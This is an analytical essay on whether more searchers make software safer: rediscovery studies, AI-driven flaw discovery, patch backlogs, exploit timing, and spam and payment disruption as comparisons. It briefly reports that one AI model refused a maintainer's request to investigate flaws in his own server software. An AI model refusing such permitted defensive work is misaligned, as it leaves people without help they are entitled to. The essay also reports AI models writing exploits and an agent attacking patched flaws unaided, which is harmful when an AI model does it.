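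This is encouraging, but slow. Half of the old flaws that people eventually reported in OpenBSD took more than two and a half years to surface. Nobody recorded how many people were searching either, as Ozment and Schechter point out, so some of the decline could mean that fewer people were looking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years and that let an attacker crash a machine from a distance. It had therefore been present for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Their model allowed for survivors, but this one had outlasted decades of review by some of the most careful programmers in the field. (Nobody had reported it, at any rate. Someone may have found it and kept quiet.)

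The best evidence on whether more people find more flaws comes from bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 bounty programmes on the website HackerOne. The number of valid reports grew with the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers as another received on average about 2.1 times as many reports.

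Maillart and colleagues attribute this to differences among the researchers. Each one finds the flaws that suit their skills and habits, then stops finding new ones, while someone with a different background can still find more. Discoveries come fastest just after a programme opens, and after ten weeks the typical rate is about 40% of what it was after one week. A company that wants more finds should therefore recruit new people, not just encourage the ones it has.

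A company with more software probably attracts more researchers and also has more flaws, which may explain some of the pattern. New programmes also drew some reports away from existing ones, where reports fell by between one and two a month for each new launch. Still, nothing in these data suggests that the extra researchers' effort was wasted.

The explanation is less comfortable when applied to attackers. If every searcher finds flaws that others would miss, so does an attacker.

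### Why rediscovery matters so much

Suppose an attacker has found one flaw in a program that has thousands. Fixing a different flaw is useful, but the attacker can still get in until a defender finds and fixes the same one. How often defenders do so depends on the rate of rediscovery.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), built a case against much of the flaw-hunting business on this point. Imagine a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the software's maker publishes a patch, every attacker learns of the flaw, and attackers break into the machines of people who are slow to install the patch. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the researcher stays silent, an attacker may find the flaw later and use it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, before it becomes public and the same wave of attacks follows. But perhaps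 no attacker ever finds it, and then it costs nothing. If p is the chance that an attacker would rediscover the flaw, reporting it reduces the expected harm only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

For example, if the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, p has to be above 80%. If they would do equal damage, p has to be above 50%.

Rescorla then looked for signs of rediscovery in a public database of flaws, using assumptions that favoured reporting. He could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given release at a constant rate, which would mean that there are too many for anyone to find them all and that p is close to zero. On the reading of the data most favourable to flaw-hunters, they find half of the flaws in about two and a half years. He found little evidence that looking for flaws was worth the effort, and suggested putting some of that effort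 into recovering from attacks instead.

Ozment and Schechter wrote their OpenBSD study partly as a reply to Rescorla. They had better data on when each flaw first appeared, and they did find a decline. Rescorla's inequality also depends on people being slow to patch. As he acknowledged, quick automatic updates would lower C_pub and strengthen the case for reporting, and software makers who can fix a flaw without revealing it avoid much of the problem. But his central point doesn't depend on slow patching. If attackers would hardly ever have found the flaws that defenders find, adding defenders protects few people.

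### Why do estimates of rediscovery differ?

Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often different people find the same flaw. Both were relevant to a debate about whether the American government should report the flaws it discovers or keep them for spying. Keeping them secret is risky if someone else is likely to find them too.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined a private collection of 207 exploits for flaws with no public patch, covering 2002 to 2016. They checked which of the flaws other people had since found and made public. Of the flaws still secret at the start of a period, 5.76% became public in a typical year and 0.87% in a typical 90 days. Over the 14 years, about 40% became public. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years.

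Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports among more than 2,600 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL. Someone else had reported the same flaw in 12.7% of cases. The rate was 21.9% for Android, 14% for Firefox, 10.8% for Chrome and 3.4% for OpenSSL, which had two duplicates among 57 flaws. An earlier version of the paper gave higher figures for the browsers, partly because it counted duplicates from Google's own automatic testing.

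The gap between Herr and colleagues' estimate and RAND's is wider than it looks, because Herr and colleagues could observe a duplicate only between the first report of a flaw and its public announcement, after which people had little reason to report it. More than 60% of the duplicates in Chrome and Android arrived within a month. So perhaps one flaw in eight had a second finder in a fairly short time, compared with fewer than one in 100 over 90 days in RAND's collection.

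Much of this difference probably comes from the kinds of flaws studied. The owners of RAND's collection wanted exploits that would keep working, so they had good reason to hold flaws that others would not find. Every flaw in the other study already had at least one public reporter, and the products were popular ones where many people search in the same places, often with the same tools. The studies also had different requirements for a second discovery. Someone had to make public a flaw from RAND's secret collection, whereas in the other study someone had to report a flaw to a company that already had a report of it.

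Neither study counts attackers who find a flaw and keep it secret, so both may understate how many people know about it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this objection to the RAND study, which measures how often secret flaws become public, not quite the question that worries critics of government secrecy. The journalist Hanno Böck adds that people who own collections of secret flaws decide whether to share them, and that others may have refused because they didn't like what their data would show. A leak of hacking tools from America's National Security Agency provides a small outside check. Herr and colleagues point out that attackers were already using one of five serious flaws in the leak before the software's maker patched it, but they warn against reading much into five cases.

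Of the two figures, RAND's is more relevant to the argument from numbers because it measures how often defenders expose a flaw that somebody is secretly holding. An attacker with a similar stock of 20 flaws would lose about one in a year. If searches are random, doubling public searching would raise the loss to about two, leaving the attacker with about 18.

Ablon and Bogart also provide an indirect test of Linus's law. If having more people read code helps expose its flaws, secret flaws in open-source code should become public sooner than those in code that only its owner can read. The expected life of an exploit was 6.5 years for open-source code and 6.9 years for closed code, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This part of the analysis covered only 127 exploits, so it could have missed a real effect, but a large one would probably have shown up.

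Low rediscovery does give defenders more time to fix the flaws they find first. If attackers find a given flaw no faster than the public found the flaws RAND studied, they have about a 1% chance of finding it during a 60-day fix lag, compared with 45% in the invented example of the race. But fixing such a flaw probably won't deprive attackers of one they already have.

### What has AI search changed?

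These studies date from when finding a serious flaw usually took an expert days or weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to its model Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for flaws before comparable models became widely available. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws.

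Some of those will turn out not to be real flaws. Security firms (and in a few cases Anthropic itself) checked 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were that serious. A later analysis for the security company VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), is more sceptical. At that point, Anthropic's public ledger showed more findings withdrawn or marked as duplicates than fixed, and the software's maintainers rated only about half of the findings high or critical, while Claude had rated nine in ten that way. Even if a large share of the findings are discarded, far more remain than the earlier studies dealt with.

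People using AI also seem to keep finding the same flaws. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, told a security mailing list in April that separate groups using language models were reporting the same flaw during the embargo, the period when a flaw is supposed to stay secret while somebody writes the patch. He was supporting another member's advice to treat any flaw that an AI model finds as already public. In May, Linus Torvalds complained that the Linux security list had become almost unmanageable because of "different people finding the same things with the same tools". In a passage quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), he wrote that anyone who finds a bug with AI should assume that somebody else has found it too.

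VulnCheck's analyses of the ledger provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* noted that developers had patched several flaws before Anthropic reported them. The company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. By about September, Garrity had counted 18 findings that were patched before Anthropic reported them, and two that the ledger marked as duplicates. If all 18 are among the 202 findings that the ledger listed as fixed, they make up about 9% of that group, which is no higher than Herr and colleagues' figure from before AI search. Developers may also have removed some of these flaws by accident when they rewrote the code. But Anthropic had by then reported fewer than a tenth of its findings, which gives other people more time to find the rest first.

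These are mostly cases of defenders duplicating each other's work. There is less evidence on whether attackers find the same flaws. In its report on the first half of 2026 (summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*), VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted searches, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. The share might be higher if attackers' own AI searches regularly found the same flaws, although secret attacks can take a long time to be discovered.

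In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had developed a zero-day exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication (the second check after a password) in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. Google believes with high confidence that they used an AI model to find the flaw and write the exploit, which contained explanatory notes and an invented severity score of the sort that language models produce. The group planned to attack many systems at once, but Google discovered the flaw before the planned attack and worked with the tool's maker to patch it.

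This was a clear success for defenders. It also shows that AI can find flaws that older scanning tools miss, since the program ran normally and the mistake was in a decision about whom to trust. It is less clear that having more people looking for flaws helped, because the defender was one very large company and may not have found this one by searching the code. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* credits the discovery to Google's threat intelligence team in one place and to Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding flaws, in another. If Big Sleep found the flaw by searching the code, this was the kind of rediscovery that disarms an attacker. But Google evidently had the criminals' script to examine, so its analysts may have found the flaw by watching the criminals.

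### Does more rediscovery strengthen the case for numbers?

More rediscovery certainly makes each find by a defender more valuable, since it is more likely to be a flaw that an attacker has or soon will have. In Rescorla's inequality it raises p. What it does for headcount is less obvious, and a small invented example helps. Suppose that defenders fix whatever they find at once, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day model, and that each searcher on either side finds five flaws. On average, an attacker is left with this many that still work:

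| How the searches overlap | 1 defender | 50 defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Random finds among 10,000 flaws | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Random finds among 100 flaws | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Everyone's tool finds the same five | 0 | 0 |

When there are 10,000 flaws, even 50 defenders find hardly any of the attacker's five. When everyone runs the same tool and gets the same results, 50 defenders protect no better than one, because the other 49 send duplicate reports. Adding defenders makes a big difference only in the middle row, where searchers get different results and there are few enough flaws for a crowd to find most of them.

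RAND's collection seems to fit the top row, and the complaints from Lang and Torvalds seem to fit the bottom one. If AI is moving software from the top row towards the bottom, defenders' prospects improve, but having many of them on the same program does not become more valuable, or not for long. A single company that searches early can do as much as a crowd. This is roughly the assumption behind giving Mythos Preview to 50 organisations before anyone else.

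The bottom row also depends on both sides having equivalent tools. An attacker with a stronger model, or a cleverer way of using the same one, will find flaws that defenders miss, however many defenders are searching. Anthropic says that models already available to the public can find many flaws, but not the most sophisticated ones. A large group using those models would find the easy flaws, but the hard ones would remain for anyone with better tools to find.

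More searchers could still help a lot by covering more programs. Fifty people with the same AI tool would mostly duplicate each other's work if they all searched Linux, but not if each searched a different program, and there are far more programs than Anthropic and its partners can examine. Many belong to companies that keep their code private, so only their own staff can search it properly. This is a better argument for wide access than Raymond's because it doesn't depend on more people checking the same code. It does depend on the owner of each neglected program searching it before an attacker does, and if the owner never does, the first person to run the tool on it may well be an attacker.

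## Once a flaw is found, does the fix arrive in time?

Finding a flaw does not protect anyone by itself. Someone has to confirm that it is real (triage), tell the software's maintainers privately, write a patch and release it. The patch then has to be installed on the computers that run the faulty code. Different people control each stage of this fix lag, so a crowd of willing helpers can be useful at one stage but unable to help at the next.

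### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic (2026) keeps the fullest public record of these stages, a dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 the models had flagged 37,966 distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities, counted before anyone checked them. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real. Maintainers of 680 projects had received reports of 5,087 flaws and, as far as Anthropic knew, had patched 629.

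Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers preferred that. Only the other 1,862 came from the firms' reviews, so the firms had confirmed about 4,100 flaws that they had not reported. Some of these were duplicates of known bugs, but Anthropic says many real ones were waiting because nobody had the capacity to report them.

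More people with the right skills would help here. Anthropic says human review limits its pace, and reviewers can work on different candidate flaws at the same time. They have to be trustworthy, since each of them learns how to attack software that has no patch yet.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the figures for 22 May to a security mailing list, which makes a comparison possible:

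| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Known patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The low shares partly reflect how new many of the reports were. By convention, a finder gives maintainers 90 days before making a flaw public, and a maintainer who received a report in October had used only a fraction of that time. A fairer test is to count only the flaws that maintainers had heard about by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, 967 of them, or 61%, would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The real share is probably higher, because some of the patches must have been for later reports.

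Even this figure may be inaccurate. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered its November totals after discovering that many of its reports described the same flaws, so the May count may include duplicates too. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. On the other hand, a patch counts as soon as the maintainers release it, even if nobody has installed it.

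### Why not ask more people to write patches?

By May, Anthropic thought that verifying, reporting and patching flaws had become harder than finding them. Several maintainers told the company they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they had time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only patched flaws, and maintainers had by then patched just 75 of the 530 serious ones on their lists.

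This looks a lot like the queue that Cosandal and colleagues modelled, where adding searchers is a poor use of resources once the patching team is behind. Extra reports can even make things worse. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of some bug-bounty programmes to backlogs of reports. One of these was the programme for cURL, a free data-transfer tool that many other programs use.

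Anyone can propose a patch for an open-source program. But somebody who knows the code has to check that the patch works and doesn't break anything else, and only the few people who control the project, often volunteers, can release it. A project could recruit more maintainers, but it takes time to learn who is competent and honest. The xz backdoor came from someone who had volunteered to help an overworked maintainer.

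Companies can fix their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, companies used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Over several months, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported. The comparison is loose because the flaws may not have been equally serious. Anthropic attributes the companies' speed to the fact that they were fixing their own code and did not have to go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

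This is a qualified success for wide access, since the customers used a model that anyone could buy to improve software that outsiders could not have repaired. But it depended on the customers having authority over the code. Giving the model to another million people without that authority would not have added patches at the same rate.

### When a hint is enough

The more people know about a flaw under embargo, the more likely it is that one of them will leak something about it. If each person has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the risk is about 1% with ten people and nearly 10% with 100. Until recently, a small leak mattered less, because an attacker who heard that a program had some problem with file names still had to do the skilled work of finding the flaw.

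Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes how this changed for web-server software he helps maintain. In August, a trading firm privately reported a flaw that gave outsiders access to restricted files. Before looking at the details, he asked an AI agent to investigate that general kind of problem. Claude Fable refused for security reasons, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, agreed and found several related flaws. His agent built a working exploit in under a minute.

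He then posted the proposed patch in public so that more people could check it, as Raymond would have recommended. Within about ten minutes, his own web server was receiving attempts to exploit the flaw. He concluded that attackers use automated systems to monitor public code for security fixes.

The timing of the requests is suggestive but not conclusive, since attackers constantly try this sort of trick on web servers. His own experiment is better evidence, because he knew exactly how little he had told the agent. It also agrees with an older test he cites, in which Fang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 87% of them when it had a public description of each flaw, and 7% when it didn't. Models are far more capable now, so they probably need less description.

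Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Simon Willison, who concludes that finding flaws this quickly seems incompatible with how open-source projects handle embargoes. In the replies, a reader lists Madhavapeddy's suggestions for adapting, which include writing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously, and blocking attacks at the network level before they reach software that has no patch.

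Developers who write a fix in private lose the outside reviewers who make open code attractive, at the moment when a mistake in the patch would do the most damage. But if the patch is public, those reviewers need time to read and understand it, and an attacker's agent can start working on an exploit before they finish.

### How fast do attackers move?

Published figures on how fast attackers and defenders act measure different things, and people often confuse them. Time to exploit runs from the release of a patch to the first known attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher's (2026) overview of the annual report from Google's security firm Mandiant, gives an estimated mean of −7 days for 2025. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

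On the defenders' side, Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises a yearly study of data breaches by the telephone company Verizon. This edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains the patching records that the security firm Qualys contributed to the study.

| Reported by | Clock starts | Clock stops | Type of average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
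| Kutscher | Maintainer releases the patch | First known attack | Mean | −7 days |
| Help Net Security, from Verizon | Organisation detects the flaw | Organisation has fully patched it | Median | 43 days, up from 32 |
| Abbasi | Organisation detects one copy of the flaw | Organisation fixes that copy | Median | 9 days, unchanged |

For several reasons, the 50-day difference between the two figures does not mean that attackers have a 50-day lead.

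A few extreme cases can dominate a mean. Suppose attackers use one flaw for 100 days before its patch comes out, and start using nine others three days after their patches come out. The mean time to exploit is then about −7 days, although owners had three days to install nine of the ten patches. An older data set on the time between a flaw's disclosure and its patch shows a similar effect. Google Cloud reports a mean of about nine days, but in 59% of cases the patch came out on the day of disclosure, so the median was zero. One Windows flaw, patched five months after disclosure, helped raise the mean.

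Time to exploit also covers only the flaws that attackers are known to have used. VulnCheck's figures for 2025, which longform.social reposted, put these at barely 1% of the flaws disclosed that year. Of the 884 flaws known to be exploited in 2025, nearly a third were attacked on or before the day of disclosure. Installing patches promptly could have helped with the rest. The first attack often hits only one target. If a spy agency secretly uses a flaw against a foreign ministry, the time to exploit is negative, but a dentist's office may still have weeks to install the patch.

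The gap between 43 days and nine probably comes from what each study counts. A company with 1,000 vulnerable computers has fully patched the flaw only when it has dealt with the slowest one, which is a weakest-link measure, while the nine-day median treats each copy separately. (The Center for Internet Security adds to the confusion by calling Verizon's median a mean.)

For most owners, the important question is how soon attackers start using a flaw widely after the patch is released. The most recent large study of this is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which Greig (2026) summarises in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Google attributes the rise in exploitation in 2026 to the rapid use of flaws that were already public, rather than to a surge in new zero-days, and suggests that attackers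 may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust, software that companies use for remote access. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day.

By November, some attackers had apparently automated the whole process. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a system that attacked already patched flaws without human input.

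These cases suggest that the attackers' rate in the race formula jumps when the patch comes out. At the pace of rediscovery in RAND's collection, a flaw kept secret for 90 days has about a 0.9% chance of becoming known to someone else. If attackers who want to use the flaw then take four days on average after the patch's release to build an exploit, and an owner takes nine days to install the patch, the chance that the attackers are ready first is 1 − e^(−9/4), or about 89%. The 89% figure applies only to the small share of flaws that attackers bother with, and AI has probably raised the 0.9% figure. But for those flaws, most of the danger comes after defenders have found and fixed them.

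### Who has to install the patch?

In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. About two months later, on 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a program that used the flaw to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. It locked victims' files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. Defenders had completed the first four stages weeks before the attack, but many owners had not installed the patch.

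One British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, then did much to stop WannaCry. He noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address before starting its attack, and he registered the address. Copies of the program that could reach it then shut down. Like Freund's discovery of the xz backdoor, this was a best-shot success that depended on an oddity in the attackers' code.

More recent records suggest that organisations are fixing more flaws but falling further behind. Qualys tracks flaws that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists as known to be under attack. Four weeks after a listing, 35% of the vulnerable copies in its 2025 data were still unfixed, compared with 27% in 2024. Organisations fixed more copies than in any earlier year, but the total number of copies grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Verizon similarly found that organisations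 had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier.

Qualys sells tools that automate patching, so it has a commercial reason to stress the failure of manual work, and some of the growth may come from its monitoring more machines. Even so, extra effort may not be enough. In its records, organisations patched 63.7 million copies before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than the year before, but their share of the total fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

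The AI search boom can't have caused any of this, because the data end before it began. Mandiant also does not attribute the 2025 breaches to AI.

Browsers avoid most of the problem because their makers deliver the updates. Most copies of Firefox update themselves, so when Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, it could write, test and send out the fixes itself without having to persuade each user to learn about the flaws. Google has gone further with Chrome and now builds small updates into the browser so that fixes reach people sooner.

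Madhavapeddy points out that he can't do this, because other programmers build his code into their own products and he does not control the computers where those products run. After he releases a fix, each of those programmers may have to release a new version, and then each of their customers may have to install it.

Protecting additional benign users takes almost no extra work when the maker delivers the update, but it takes more when each owner has to install it. Either way, these users don't protect others, except by keeping their own machines from spreading an infection.

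### What haste costs

Companies have good reasons not to install every patch immediately. A patch changes working software and can stop other programs from running. Careful organisations test it first and may wait for a night or weekend, when a failure would do less harm.

Automatic delivery doesn't remove this risk, and it can spread a mistake to everyone at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

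The number of patches in 2026 has made careful testing much harder. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July monthly release, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install patches for flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration within about a week. *Bugmageddon?* cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that links the outages to hurried patching. This is plausible, though large organisations also have outages for other reasons.

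Even very reliable patches cause trouble in such numbers. Suppose each fix has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking something important. A release with 100 fixes would have about a 10% chance of doing so, and one with 622 fixes about a 46% chance. Owners can reduce this risk by testing for longer, but that also gives attackers more time to study the patches.

The bank's contractors show clearly that having more people can help. Many people can share the work of installing patches inside one large organisation, and a rich bank can hire them. A small hospital has to install many of the same patches but cannot hire extra people to do it.

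### Is the backlog a passing phase?

Optimists reasonably reply that AI can also write and test patches, so the slow stages may speed up too. They add that every patch removes a flaw for good, so the number of old flaws should eventually dwindle. Anthropic expects developers to use models like Mythos in time to catch most flaws before releasing a program, which would leave far fewer to patch in a hurry.

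The first part of the reply already has some support from Firefox and from the 2,100 flaws that companies fixed in their own code. The network-security company Palo Alto Networks also included more than five times as many patches as usual in one release. These organisations all have paid engineers and control what they ship. Madhavapeddy gives two reasons why volunteer projects are not fixing flaws any faster, even though exploits have become easy to produce. Many maintainers have no access to the strongest models, and writing a patch that breaks nothing else takes more work than writing an exploit. Pesoli and colleagues, whom he quotes, argue that AI should help maintainers validate, prioritise and fix flaws, because finding flaws and drafting reports is no longer the hard part.

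The queue on Anthropic's dashboard is still growing. Between May and November, maintainers patched about 530 more flaws and received about 3,500 more reports. If the reports had stopped on 2 November and patching had continued at the same average pace, clearing the queue would have taken nearly four years. Patching will probably speed up, since it was faster in this period than before, and maintainers will decide that some flaws are not worth fixing. But most of the 37,966 candidates had not yet reached any maintainer.

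It is harder to tell whether the supply of old flaws is running down. On 9 November, according to a headline listed by Hendrix and Faler, Linus Torvalds saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Torvalds is well placed to judge this for Linux, but AI searchers reached Linux early, and there is no sign of a peak across all software. Monthly public disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. In late September, CISA reported more than 67,000 for the year so far, and by 13 November *The Register* counted over 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. If those two counts are comparable, the autumn pace was well above August's record.

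A successful clean-up would also begin with a surge in disclosures, because people have to find old flaws before they can remove them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, too, more effort on both sides helps attackers first and defenders later. The number of disclosures can't show whether a clean-up is working, since it also rises when AI models improve or when people search programs that nobody had examined before. A better test would be to run the same AI model over the same software a year later and see how many fewer flaws it finds.

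The backlog includes serious flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws discovered by AI let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. Attackers are using more flaws than before but a smaller share of those available, at least among the attacks that have been noticed. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that rate the annual number would rise by about two-thirds, while disclosures have more than doubled.

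## Why did spam filtering turn many users into protection?

Anyone can help stop spam by clicking a button, whereas fixing a flaw in OpenSSL takes rare skills and a maintainer's approval. Most people click the button to tidy their own inbox, but doing so also protects strangers. This makes spam filtering the clearest case of a benign majority protecting against a malicious minority.

Gmail, Google's email service, has more than 2.5 billion users. When one of them marks a message as spam, Google combines that report with everyone else's and uses them as labels, examples that train a machine-learning system to tell spam from wanted mail. Kumaran's *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters* lists some of the signals the filters use, including the internet address and domain a message came from, whether the sender has authenticated itself, and how users have responded. Users can also train the filters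 by showing that they want a sender's mail. Google updates the filter on its own servers, so each update protects everybody at once, including people who have never reported anything.

Spam filtering avoids most of what slows down software patches. Users have nothing to install, and free riding does little damage because reporting spam takes a second and immediately benefits the person who does it. In *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Wen (2024) tells Gmail users that a report cleans up their own inbox while "helping billions of others too".

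Extra spam reports are also welcome because machines do most of the reading, whereas extra bug reports can swamp a volunteer maintainer. Wen writes that a language model Google introduced in 2024 reviews 1,000 times as much user-reported spam each day as before. Arab News' *Google claims AI helped block 99% of malicious ads before release* reports a smaller gain in advertising, where Google says its Gemini model helped it act on four times as many user reports as the year before.

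### A million copies of one message

Suppose a spammer sends the same advertisement to a million Gmail users over several hours, and one recipient in 100 reports it. (These numbers are invented.) By the time 30,000 messages have arrived, Google has 300 reports.

People complain about legitimate mail too, but much less. According to the email company Leave Me Alone, Google recommends that bulk senders keep their complaint rate below 0.1%. A newsletter at that limit would have drawn about 30 complaints from 30,000 messages. Chance could not plausibly raise that to the 300 complaints the advertisement drew, so Google can safely block the other 970,000 messages. The people who complained were 0.03% of the advertisement's intended recipients, and their reports protected 97% of them.

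Google could act even sooner. After 3,000 messages it would have 30 reports where a newsletter would have three, and that would almost never happen by chance either. Waiting for more reports guards against mistakes and costs little when the campaign is huge. For smaller campaigns it matters a lot, as these shares of recipients who get the message before the block show:

| Messages in the campaign | Filter acts after 300 reports | Filter acts after 30 reports |
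|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 30% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% |

Adding benign users helps here even if the new users do no more than the existing ones. The filter lets through the first 30,000 messages whether a campaign targets one million people or ten million, so each person's risk falls as the service grows. If the number of campaigns grew in proportion to the number of users, each user would see no more spam than before. In the race for a software flaw, by contrast, doubling both sides left defenders worse off.

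Pooled reports can also work in a much smaller group. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a 15-month experiment with 14,000 employees of one company. It found that the company could use employees' reports to detect phishing quickly and effectively over the long run.

### Why 28 customers were enough

Filters blocked most spam for most people, but spammers kept sending it. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) found out why by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam. They altered some of its messages to link to harmless copies of the spammers' websites, then counted the visitors.

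Over 26 days, Storm addressed about 348 million of the altered messages to potential customers of an online pharmacy. Mail servers accepted about 83 million of them, the site received 10,522 visits, and 28 people tried to buy something. In Kanich and colleagues' test accounts, the big providers' filters let only about seven messages in 100,000 reach the inbox at Gmail, about two at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. This was one campaign over a short period, however.

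The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, but hiring somebody to send the 350 million messages would have cost more than $25,000 at the going rate. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspect that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and paid for little beyond a few good programmers. The researchers estimate that they had intercepted only about 1.5% of the network, so the whole campaign may have earned about $7,000 a day, and $3.5 million a year if it never stopped.

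One buyer in 12 million recipients was apparently enough to keep spammers in business. Spam stayed profitable even though almost everyone ignored it, because sending another message cost almost nothing. Filters even pushed spammers to send more, since fewer of their messages reached the few people who would buy.

Benign users could also enlarge the Storm botnet. In two other Storm campaigns, 541 people ran a program that Kanich and colleagues had substituted for the real malware, which would have added their computers to the botnet.

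### Who could cut off the money?

Most of the pharmacies' customers paid by card, and a seller needs a bank to accept card payments. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed up their finding from the previous year that three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in over 95% of the spam they studied. A seller could replace a lost web address in minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank could take weeks, and the seller might forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars that the old bank had held back to cover refunds.

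Companies whose products the sellers were counterfeiting began to exploit this. An investigator would buy something from a site, trace the bank that took the payment, and complain to Visa or MasterCard, which could fine the bank. McCoy and colleagues tracked 40 sales programmes over two years by making purchases of their own. In all but a handful of cases, an account that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. This is what happened the next time they tried to buy from a programme that had stopped using an account:

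| Goods, and whether the old account drew a complaint | Accounts | Same bank | New bank | No successful purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |
| Pharmacy, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacy, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |

Complaints drove both kinds of seller away from their banks, and losing a bank could cost a programme more than $1 million in forfeited funds. But only the software sellers became more likely to stop taking orders altogether, and that evidence comes from just 16 accounts. Evidence from the whole trade is stronger. Microsoft began complaining in November 2011, and Savage (2013), one of the researchers, reported in a talk that 90% of the counterfeit-software programmes had folded and that new ones shut down quickly.

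McCoy and colleagues attribute the software campaign's success to persistence. It targeted every programme and every new account the programmes opened, so no bank had a reason to take them on as clients. The pharmacies were a larger and more profitable business, and the complaints against them were less thorough.

The surviving sellers adapted. Some demanded identity documents to deter investigators, but this also deterred customers, and a marketer for one pharmacy programme complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their banks. Pharmacies disguised their payments as sales of groceries or cosmetics. McCoy (2016) reported that rogue payment processors were by then sharing blacklists to screen out test purchases.

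Switching payment methods was harder. Some software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without success. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy later studied the leaked customer records of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee (*Undermining Cybercrime*, 2017). After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to move to Bitcoin.

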